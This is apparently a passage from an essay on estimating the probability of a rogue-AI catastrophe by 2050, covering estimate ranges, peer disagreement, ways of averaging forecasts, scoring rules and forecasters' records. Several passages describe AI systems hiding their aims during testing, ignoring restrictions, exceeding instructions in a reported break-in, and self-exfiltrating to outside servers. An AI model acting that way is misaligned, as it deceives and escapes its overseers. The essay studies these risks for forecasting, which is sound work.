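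The range means something slightly different on each view. A permissivist thinks everyone inside it may be fully rational, while a defender of uniqueness thinks only one credence is correct and the range contains the candidates that nobody has been able to rule out. On her view, people who hold the other credences in the range have made a mistake, but one that we can't identify and shouldn't blame them for. She would also expect the range to shrink as people think harder about the same evidence, while a permissivist might expect some of it to remain. A forecaster can work out the range in the same way whichever view is right.

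### Finding the range for an estimate

The forecaster can find the range of reasonable estimates by asking which of her inputs the evidence doesn't settle, and what other values a careful person could use for them. For example, she might estimate the chance of a rogue AI catastrophe by 2050 from three steps. For each step, she writes down her own probability and the lowest and highest she thinks an informed person could defend.

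| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Low | Her own | High | Total if she changes only this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AI systems able to overpower human control | 50% | 80% | 95% | 2.5% to 4.8% |
| At least one of them works against its operators and escapes their control | 2% | 20% | 60% | 0.4% to 12% |
| People fail to stop it before it causes a catastrophe | 5% | 25% | 60% | 0.8% to 9.6% |
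| All three | 0.05% | 4% | 34% | |

The forecaster needs a reason for each limit. For the second step, someone could defend 2% by arguing that companies will test their systems thoroughly and withdraw the ones that misbehave. Someone else could defend 60% by arguing that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power, and that agents have already ignored restrictions they understood. The forecaster doesn't have to find either argument convincing, but she should reject a limit if she can point to an error in the argument for it.

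Rosen suggests that if a view is unreasonable, we should be able to locate the mistake, or at least name a sensible principle that its holder rejects. The forecaster can use this to test figures just outside her limits. If her upper limit is 60% but she can't say what would be wrong with 70%, she should raise the limit.

The last column shows which disagreements matter most. Moving the estimate for the first step from its lower to its upper limit changes the total by a factor of less than two, while doing the same for the second changes it by a factor of thirty. She would therefore learn little by arguing with a critic about when powerful AI will arrive. Herrington's team has built an online map of AI threats where users can enter their own probabilities for each route to disaster, see how sensitive the total is to their assumptions, and compare their views with other people's.

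She should also try changes that the table leaves out, such as a different base rate or a higher chance that her whole argument is mistaken.

### Which combinations a person could hold

Some combinations conflict with what we already know. Suppose somebody accepts the high values for the last two steps, applies them to each new system separately, and says that today's best models are already powerful enough. Each model would then have a 36% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances were independent, ten models would have only about a 1% chance of causing none:

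0.64¹⁰ = 0.012

Companies have released more models than that without a catastrophe, so the forecaster can drop this combination. They could still hold the high values for more powerful future systems.

Facts can also rule out one reason for an estimate without ruling out the estimate itself. The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI systems sometimes exceed their instructions, so nobody can now defend 2% for the second step by saying that they never do. But someone can still defend 2% by arguing that companies will fix the problem before systems become much more powerful.

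It is less clear whether anyone would hold all three low values or all three high ones. If each person's answer to one step were independent of their answers to the others, very few people would end up at either extreme. But a person's opinions tend to be correlated. The concerned experts and the sceptics in the 2023 project, for example, differed on several such steps.

A single belief could lead someone to choose all the high values. A person who thinks superintelligent systems will outthink us at everything could expect them to arrive soon, hide their aims during testing, and defeat any attempt to stop them. Likewise, someone who expects AI to remain a set of limited tools could choose all the low values because they think powerful systems might never arrive, few would have aims of their own, and any that escaped would be weak enough to contain.

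Other people's reasons for giving one step a very low or very high estimate would be inconsistent with an equally extreme estimate for the next. Suppose someone gives the second step 2% because he expects excellent safeguards. A system that got past them would have to be unusually capable or deceptive, so he should think people are less likely to stop it. If he raises the third step from 5% to 20%, his total rises from 0.05% to 0.2%. Someone else might give the second step 60% because she thinks safeguards are so poor that even clumsy systems will escape. People would catch many of the clumsy ones, so she might have to lower the third step from 60% to 30%, which would reduce her total from 34% to 17%.

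The forecaster should therefore keep 0.05% and 34% as the ends of her range only if she can describe a consistent view that leads to each. She can, though these views are narrower than they appear in the table. She should not treat the range as a 90% interval, because the procedure doesn't assign a probability to any part of it.

### Explaining one's own place in the range

Once the forecaster has the range, she has to explain why she holds 4%. Moving to the middle of the range would be a mistake, partly because it has no obvious middle. The ordinary average of 0.05% and 34% is about 17%, the geometric mean is 1.3%, and neither reflects anyone's reasons for an estimate.

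She can instead go through the steps. She might give the second step 20%. She thinks 2% is too low because agents have already broken rules to complete a task, but she doubts 60% because companies can still observe and retrain their systems. A reader who thinks retraining only teaches systems to hide their aims will then know which number to change.

Her 4% is closer in percentage points to the bottom of the range, but it would take less evidence to move her to the top. Moving her up to 34% would take evidence about 12 times as probable if there will be a catastrophe as if there won't, while moving her down to 0.05% would take evidence about 83 times as probable if there won't be one.

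She can also use her steps to examine other people's published estimates, though these may cover different events and deadlines. To reach 99.99%, Yampolskiy would have to give every step a probability of at least 99.99%. He would also have to be almost certain that his argument was sound. If it had even a 1% chance of being badly flawed, and a catastrophe were only 50% likely in that case, his estimate could be at most 99.5%.

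LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% has a similar difficulty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that his argument for safety is mistaken, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then at least 0.05%, five times his limit. LeCun could answer that the risk would be far below 1% even if his argument failed. If he gave a reason for this and the forecaster could find no error in it, she would have to extend her range of reasonable estimates downwards, even if she kept her own estimate at 4%.

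## Deciding how far to move toward other people's estimates

The forecaster reached 4% by reading the evidence herself. She considered other people's arguments, but she hasn't yet given any weight to the mere fact that some well-informed people believe 0.1% and others 25%. Her 4% is therefore an independent impression. Once she adjusts it for what other people believe and how much she trusts their judgment, it will become an all-things-considered credence.

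She should act on the all-things-considered credence, because other people's opinions are evidence that she may have made a mistake. But she should also keep the 4% and be ready to report it.

### Why one number isn't enough

Suppose five people estimate a risk. One has an independent impression of 20%, and the other four each have 2%. If they write these down privately, the average is 5.6%. Now suppose they speak in turn, starting with the person at 20%, and each announces the average of their own impression and every estimate they have heard. The next speaker says 11%, halfway between 20% and 2%. The one after that averages 20%, 11% and 2%, which is 11% again, and so it goes on. An observer who averages the five announcements gets

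(20% + 11% + 11% + 11% + 11%) / 5 = 12.8%

The opening speaker's opinion now makes up 60% of the result instead of 20%, because everyone else has passed it on. Herding can arise this way among sensible people. Each speaker had a good reason to move, but the observer sees four people who seem to confirm a risk above 10%, although all four originally thought it was 2%.

*EA Concepts* therefore recommends that members of a group share their initial impressions even if these no longer match their credences. A forecaster can say "4% on my own reading, 7% after allowing for what others think". Anyone combining forecasts should use the 4%, while anyone who wants her best advice should use the 7%.

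EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who complained in a blog comment that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". The economist Robin Hanson later worried about where to draw the line, since it isn't obvious whether a fact someone looked up in an encyclopedia belongs to their own impression. The same question arises for the forecaster, who hasn't inspected the records of the Hugging Face break-in and relies on investigators who did. A workable rule is to include other people's reports and arguments in an independent impression and leave out only the weight of their conclusions about the question itself.

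### When equals disagree

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) begins with someone who trusts a weather forecaster completely. If he gives a 5% chance of rain, she would normally believe 5% too. But if she has secretly been seeding the clouds, she should believe whatever he would say if he knew about the seeding. Likewise, if an expert published a 5% estimate for rogue AI before the Hugging Face break-in, a reader who trusts him should ask what estimate he would give now.

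An adviser whose judgment seems about as good as your own is a harder case. Elga calls someone your peer on a question if, leaving aside your reasoning about it, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be right in a disagreement. He argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own, even if yours is correct.

Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you were right. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that your friend had made about seventy of the mistakes and that you were clearly the better judge. Elga considers it absurd to learn this only by comparing her answers with your own.

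Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, takes a similar view. In his example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks they should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He also thinks that if two meteorologists with equal records study the same data and arrive at a 55% and a 45% chance of rain, each should move toward the other's estimate.

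A permissivist might say that neither meteorologist has to move. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who agree on all the facts about a very sick patient. One is 65% confident in the simpler of two diagnoses, and the other is 65% confident in the one that fits the data slightly better. The treatment for the simpler diagnosis is excruciating. It seems wrong for a doctor to order it while admitting that the evidence supports his colleague's opinion just as well.

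Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence both people started from. Suppose that evidence supports a credence of 20%. You read it correctly and say 20%, while your peer misreads it and says 80%. If you both move to 50%, you move as far as he does, although only he made a mistake. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, but you say 70% and your peer says 90%. If you split the difference, 80% is then the reasonable credence for both of you on the equal weight view.

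On what Kelly calls the total evidence view, people should weigh the original evidence together with what others concluded from it. He imagines a mathematician who proves a well-known conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. Each wrongly tells her that it is flawed. She should become less confident, because she can't be certain that she is right. But a single colleague's objection should lower her confidence only somewhat, since a proof is very strong evidence.

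He also thinks the horse-race argument doesn't address his position. He holds that you may favor yourself in some disagreements where you have read the evidence better, not that you should do so in all disagreements. But it is hard to know when you have read the evidence better, since bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning.

Philosophers haven't settled the dispute. *more hope for conciliationism* reports a largely negative reception for the view that people should move a long way toward their peers, while *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues for something close to that view against Kelly. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that some of Elga's peers reject the equal weight view, and that anyone who accepts it should therefore become less confident in it.

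For rogue AI, the two positions usually give similar advice. Nobody has anything like a proof, so even on Kelly's view a peer's opinion should count for a good deal. If a forecaster finds that a colleague got a tiny probability by treating connected steps as independent, she shouldn't move halfway to his estimate. Elga's view can allow this too, although the positions seem to differ when there is a definite error. If your friend says that each share of a modest dinner comes to $280 and you calculate $28, you can favor your own answer, because you would have said beforehand that a figure you found absurd was probably wrong. It makes sense to exchange reasons and correct any errors before deciding how far to move in response to the remaining disagreement.

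### Whether the other person is a peer

Elga offers no method for rating advisers, which is most of the difficulty in deciding how far to move toward their estimates of rogue AI risk. Suppose a sceptical superforecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 0.1%, and a concerned expert who works on AI puts it at 25%. The superforecaster has the better forecasting record and the expert knows how AI systems behave, but there is no track record to show which of these qualifications matters more for predicting such a catastrophe.

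She doesn't have to rate them on the whole question at once. As Elga notes, you might count someone as a peer at arithmetic but not about euthanasia, and the steps of her estimate also call for different skills. The expert probably knows more than she does about whether a powerful system would escape its operators' control, and the superforecaster may be better at judging how governments and companies would respond. If she raises her 20% for an escape to 30%, and lowers her 25% for a failure to stop it to 15%, her total becomes

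0.8 × 0.3 × 0.15 = 3.6%

She has hardly moved from 4%, although she deferred a lot on both steps.

This doesn't work as well if the disagreement comes from a general outlook. Elga describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether people have souls and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. Even when Ann leaves aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer. If Ann leaves aside all these questions, she has too little left to judge Beth by, and the equal weight view gives her no definite answer.

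Elga uses this to explain why his view doesn't require everyone to suspend judgment about everything controversial. But it also gives people a convenient excuse for not changing their estimates. If concerned researchers trust long theoretical arguments and sceptics don't, each group can say the other is wrong about that and keep its own estimate. Something like this may have happened in the 2022 tournament, where few people changed their minds.

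But the two sides of the AI debate have more in common than Ann and Beth. Both groups in the 2023 project expected powerful AI this century, and they understood each other's arguments. They can also compare forecasts about next year's AI systems. *From Independence to Conciliationism*, which criticises the equal weight camp, describes a principle that many in that camp rely on: when people judge someone's credentials, they should not use the reasoning behind their own side of the dispute. The forecaster could then trust a sceptic less for making a string of bad predictions about AI, but not for estimating 0.1%.

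### Ways to combine the numbers

Suppose she gives the superforecaster and the expert equal weight. The halfway point between their estimates of 0.1% and 25% depends on the kind of average she uses, whereas any reasonable method gives 50% for the meteorologists' estimates of 45% and 55%.

The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle estimate when they are in order, or the mean of the middle two if n is even. For the geometric mean of odds, she converts each probability to odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

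O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

She then turns the result back into a probability, O / (1 + O). For 0.1% and 25%, the odds are 1/999 and 1/3, so

O = √(1/999 × 1/3) = 0.0183

which is a probability of 1.8%. The arithmetic mean is 12.6%, seven times as high. The table also shows a group of five, and what happens when its lowest member says one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

| Method | 0.1% and 25% | 0.1%, 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% | 0.0001%, 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% |
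|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Median | 12.6% | 4% | 4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one expert has a correct model, the others add no information, and nobody can tell which expert is right. With estimates of 0.1% and 25%, each is then equally likely to be correct, so a fair price for a bet would reflect a probability of 12.6%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for this reason and adds that it keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third, so the probabilities add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of only about 97%.

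The arithmetic mean hardly changes when an estimate near zero gets even lower. If one of two experts says 25%, the mean can't fall below 12.5%, whatever the other says. A reader of the essay imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make tickets well worth buying. The reply used the same numbers for ten people estimating the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Only the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. No formula can distinguish these cases from the numbers alone.

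The geometric mean of odds suits people who have each weighed all the considerations, and using it assumes that an extreme estimate reflects strong evidence. The result here, 1.8%, is midway between 0.1% and 25% in terms of evidence, because moving to it from either estimate would take a likelihood ratio of about 18. The result is also the same whether the group combines its estimates before or after learning something new. If a finding doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean rises to 3.5% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 22.3% if the group averages first and 20.1% if it updates first.

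*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median in two large tests. Those tests had to use questions with known answers, so they are limited evidence about rogue AI. With this method, one careless person can lower the result almost without limit. If somebody writes 0%, the combined estimate is zero even if everyone else says 90%. Before using this method, the forecaster should check that anyone who gave a tiny figure allowed for the chance that their argument was wrong.

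The median limits the influence of extreme answers, and the same guide suggests it when a group contains badly calibrated outliers that the analyst can't remove. It works best when most people are roughly right. When a group is split into two camps, the median can depend on who happened to take part. With 11 people at 0.1% and 12 at 25%, the median is 25%. If two of the people at 25% leave, the median drops to 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean only falls from 13% to 12%.

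Some analysts also raise the combined odds to a power greater than 1, which moves them further from even, because some groups' pooled forecasts have turned out to be too close to 50%. The guide suggests this only for groups with a record of that error. A power of 1.5 would change the 1.8% to 0.25%, but nobody has a record on rogue AI that could justify the change.

For the superforecaster and the expert, the choice between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds is close. The arithmetic mean is better if they differ mainly over whether to trust theoretical arguments about AI and one of them is right about that, but the geometric mean of odds is better if both have already allowed for being wrong about it. A forecaster who can't tell which case applies should give both results and explain why the results differ.

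The forecaster can also give other people less weight than herself. Suppose a colleague's independent impression is 20%, and she decides that it deserves a third of the weight. Her own odds are 1/24 and her colleague's are 1/4, so she calculates

(1/24)^(2/3) × (1/4)^(1/3) = 0.076

That is the 7% she reports alongside her 4%. The guide's author found that the choice of weights seems to matter much more than the choice of average.

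All of these methods give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates. That is wrong when people have separate evidence, like the imaginary experts whose estimates of 15% and 20% could combine to 81%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend rules that can give answers outside that range, and *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that laypeople can sometimes use one such rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

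### Signs of deferring badly

Asking someone what would change her estimate usually reveals whether she copied it from a published median. If a new survey would move her estimate but a new experiment would not, it isn't an independent impression. A copied estimate may still be sensible to act on, but it does harm if the next survey counts it as additional support for the median she copied. This could easily happen with the language models that answered 10%.

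People who learned from the same source also shouldn't be counted as independent. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a certain distinction about meaning, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it, and who couldn't believe this was an accident. If pupils believe something because their teacher does, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion, however many pupils there are.

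Statisticians can put a rough number on this. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, then averaging n of them is worth about as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are worth about two. Nobody knows the correlation for rogue AI, but people who have read the same few books and reports are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes.

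Averaging can also hide that people answered different questions. The Delphi experts' 17% for 2030 and the panel's 0.3% average to about 9%, which isn't an estimate of either group's event. The forecaster should convert both figures to her own event and deadline before combining them, or leave one out.

An average can look better supported than the estimates that went into it. Suppose fifty forecasters all put the probability of rogue AI at 5.9%, and each would raise that to 50% if they learned that current alignment methods will fail without anyone noticing. Their average is also 5.9%, and the same discovery would raise it to 50%. Testing the alignment methods might make the average more resilient, but asking another fifty people wouldn't.

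## Testing estimates of rare and distant events

Forecasters can agree and still all be wrong. We normally check forecasts against what happened, but we can't do that for a forecast of rogue AI by 2050 for decades. The tests available now are indirect, and most of them start from the way forecasters score ordinary predictions.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. If p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, her Brier score is

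(p − x)²

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened:

−ln(p) if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Lower is better on both.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
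| 1 in a million | 1.00 | almost 0 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get nearly the same Brier score but clearly different logarithmic scores. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0%.

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she states the probability she really believes. Suppose she believes q but says p. Her expected Brier penalty is

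q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first part, and the second is smallest when p equals q. A penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome would lack this property. Someone who believed an event had a 10% chance of happening would expect a penalty of 0.18 for forecasting 10% and only 0.10 for forecasting 0%.

Earthquake researchers made a subtler mistake of this kind. They ranked forecasting models with a score based on a betting pool, in which each model's reward depends on the other models' forecasts. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that this score is improper when there are three or more models. If the other forecasts are too high on average, a forecast below the true probability can have a higher expected score than the true probability itself.

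### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

A proper score is fair on average, but it may take a very large number of forecasts to tell two forecasters apart. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always states it. G does too, except that she says 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor find that we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance that F scored better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

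They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F and G differ on only one question in a hundred. Even on those questions, F's expected advantage is only about 0.0025 on the logarithmic score and 0.00003 on the Brier score, and luck changes the scores by far more than that from one question to the next. Leaving out constant factors, the number of forecasts needed is roughly 1/0.01⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/0.01⁶ for the Brier score. Including those factors, I get about two billion and two trillion, respectively.

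The most important assumption is that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99 out of 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. By my calculation, about 100,000 shared questions would be enough with either score. If we also used only questions with true probabilities below 1%, we would need about a thousand, and about five of the events would happen.

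Choosing questions for their low probability greatly shortens the test. We can't look up the true probabilities, but we can select the questions to which at least one forecaster gave less than 1%. Selecting by outcome, for instance by looking only at disasters that occurred, can make the worse forecaster look better. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 cases in which one forecaster used all the available information well and another added a large constant to every forecast. The second forecaster's mean squared error was ten times as large over all the cases, but smaller over the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). Similarly, anyone who always predicts disaster will look wise if we check only after disasters. Newspapers tend to check this way, and after the financial crisis of 2008 they gave a great deal of attention to the economists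 who had predicted it.

Even a well-chosen test can fail to distinguish between two forecasts of rare events. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 map squares and two earthquake forecasts, one giving each square a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. About ten squares will have an earthquake if the first forecast is right, and about three if the second is right. Yet when the first forecast was right, a cautious analyst would have been unable to choose between them 79% of the time using the Brier score and 70% of the time using the logarithmic score.

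By the rule of three, the smaller the probability estimate, the more questions it takes to test it. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events and none of them happens, that is enough to cast doubt on the estimates, because the chance of that result would be only about 5% if they were right. If someone says 1 in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million, it takes about 30,000 questions about events that don't happen to detect the error. The questions also have to be independent, since 300 questions about the same nuclear stand-off provide closer to one question's worth of evidence.

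A related problem affects forecasts of quantities, such as the number of deaths in a disaster. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts that differ in how they treat the most extreme values.

Narayanan and Kapoor call systematic overestimation of such risks "empirically undetectable". An ordinary forecasting record, made up mostly of elections and economic figures, can't reveal it, but the claim is too strong in general. They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up, because an unsure forecaster will avoid the huge penalty for going too low. If she gives equal weight to 0.1% and 1%, she minimises her expected logarithmic penalty by saying 0.55%, which is nearer the top of her range in ratio terms. But 0.55% is also her credence, so she hasn't exaggerated the risk.

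Their other objection still applies. Someone's answers to a thousand questions about volcanoes and coups could show that she handles small probabilities well, but not that she understands AI.

### How forecasters did on questions about AI

Some of the people who estimated the risk from AI have now been scored on shorter-term questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviewed the 38 of the 172 questions that had been settled since the 2022 tournament.

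AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance, so their penalties under logarithmic scoring were 3.8 and 2.5. Experts had also given the actual result a higher probability than superforecasters had on three other AI benchmarks.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
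| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All four tests depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to a single test, which both groups failed, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the ratios would make the results about 65 times as probable on the experts' view, but that calculation is valid only if the tests are independent.

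On the other subjects, forecasters often erred in the opposite direction. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the group's median made the forecasts considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

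The Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. On this record, neither side of the AI debate can claim to have the better forecasters. The evidence is limited, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly, and such questions do little to distinguish good forecasters from mediocre ones.

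More recent forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than a thousand thought AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them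 in September 2026.

Todd's comparison has the same weakness as the four benchmarks, since most of the misses have a common cause. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent burst of progress would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many others probably did something similar. Although forecasters underestimated AI's progress, he notes that most correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. A rogue AI catastrophe depends on both AI's abilities and events outside the laboratory, so it isn't obvious which result is the better guide.

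### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026, AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the answers of several models. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites, it was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median.

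The Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, though they normally do better in teams, and hardly updated their answers. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of bots in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, but those bots are older than the systems that reached parity.

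Good Judgment's more important complaint is that AI systems can copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. An AI system that the *Financial Times* tested on interest-rate decisions matched the market but relied heavily on market prices. There is no well-informed market price for rogue AI, and a system that searches for one will find the published surveys instead.

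The Forecasting Research Institute cites parity on ForecastBench as some basis for trusting the AI models' forecasts of catastrophe. I would give it only a little weight. Few ForecastBench questions are about events like human extinction. Also, the four models the Institute used to forecast catastrophes came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the systems it named as reaching parity came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

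### How far skill at predicting AI progress carries over

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can demonstrate skill at predicting AI milestones, and that those who have done so will probably do so again. But it is hard to infer from this skill that they can also predict a catastrophe.

The forecaster's three steps show how much such skill could help. She gave an 80% chance that somebody would build AI systems able to overpower human control by 2050, a 20% chance that one would escape, and a 25% chance that people would fail to stop it, for a total of 4%. Suppose she finds someone with a superb record on AI progress who puts the first step at 95%. If she adopts that figure, her total rises to

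0.95 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 4.75%

An excellent record of predicting progress has changed her estimate by less than one percentage point. Faster progress might also leave people less time to prepare, which would raise the probabilities of the other two steps, but a record of predicting benchmark scores is little help in estimating how much.

Other short-range questions relate more closely to the later steps. For the second step, she could forecast how often AI agents will break out of test environments, and for the third, how governments will respond to danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count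 as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

A forecaster with a good record on all three kinds of question would deserve more trust than one with a good record only on benchmarks. She would still be extrapolating, because stopping an AI much more capable than people may be nothing like regulating a product.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

If nobody can check the outcome, forecasters can be rewarded for predicting one another's estimates. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing people with good forecasting records into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. They argue that the best strategy is to work out the right answer, because the other group will be trying to do the same.

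They illustrate the idea with three people who have to estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, the others can be sure of matching her answer only by doing it too.

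Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID cases at the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win money for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had prizes drawn at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of predictions, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but better than the third.

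The method therefore works when forecasters can find good evidence and expect others to find it too. But agreement earns the prize whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe but expects the other group's median to be 1%. Her best chance of winning is to write 1%, and the organisers will never learn her real estimate. Karger and colleagues hope to prevent this by recruiting people known to be well calibrated, but nobody is known to be well calibrated about rogue AI.

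They have a better answer to the worry about private information. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this answer works only for facts people can look up. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, so future participants can start from those and barely adjust them. The estimates would then move closer together without anyone learning anything about AI.

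In the 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. People whose own views are close to the group's median can guess it more easily, so this result may not mean that better forecasters are less worried. These participants may have scored well mainly because their views were typical.

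### Smaller harms as earlier signals

Forecasters can also be scored on smaller disasters, which should come sooner and more often. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031, and an even chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so we could learn something about these forecasts within a decade.

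It is less clear what we would learn about rogue AI. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A faulty program that shuts down a power grid has not escaped human control in the relevant sense. Such an accident in 2029 would be evidence that people give AI important jobs before it is reliable, but only weak evidence that AI systems will resist being stopped. We would learn more from forecasts of harm specifically from misaligned AI, which the Institute's automated dashboard now tracks separately, at thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or equivalent damage.

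A lack of small disasters can be informative too. Someone who thinks that large catastrophes will follow a long series of smaller ones should become less worried if the smaller ones don't happen. Their absence is much weaker evidence for someone who expects a capable AI to behave well until it can win, because she has no reason to expect small disasters first.

### Updating on a warning incident

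Suppose two forecasters both put the probability of a rogue AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. They consider a possible warning sign: before the end of 2028, an AI agent copies itself to outside servers without permission and runs there for a month before anyone notices. One forecaster thinks this is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, so the incident would raise her estimate to odds of 2 to 19, or 9.5%. The other thinks it is half as likely, so it would lower his to odds of 1 to 38, or 2.6%.

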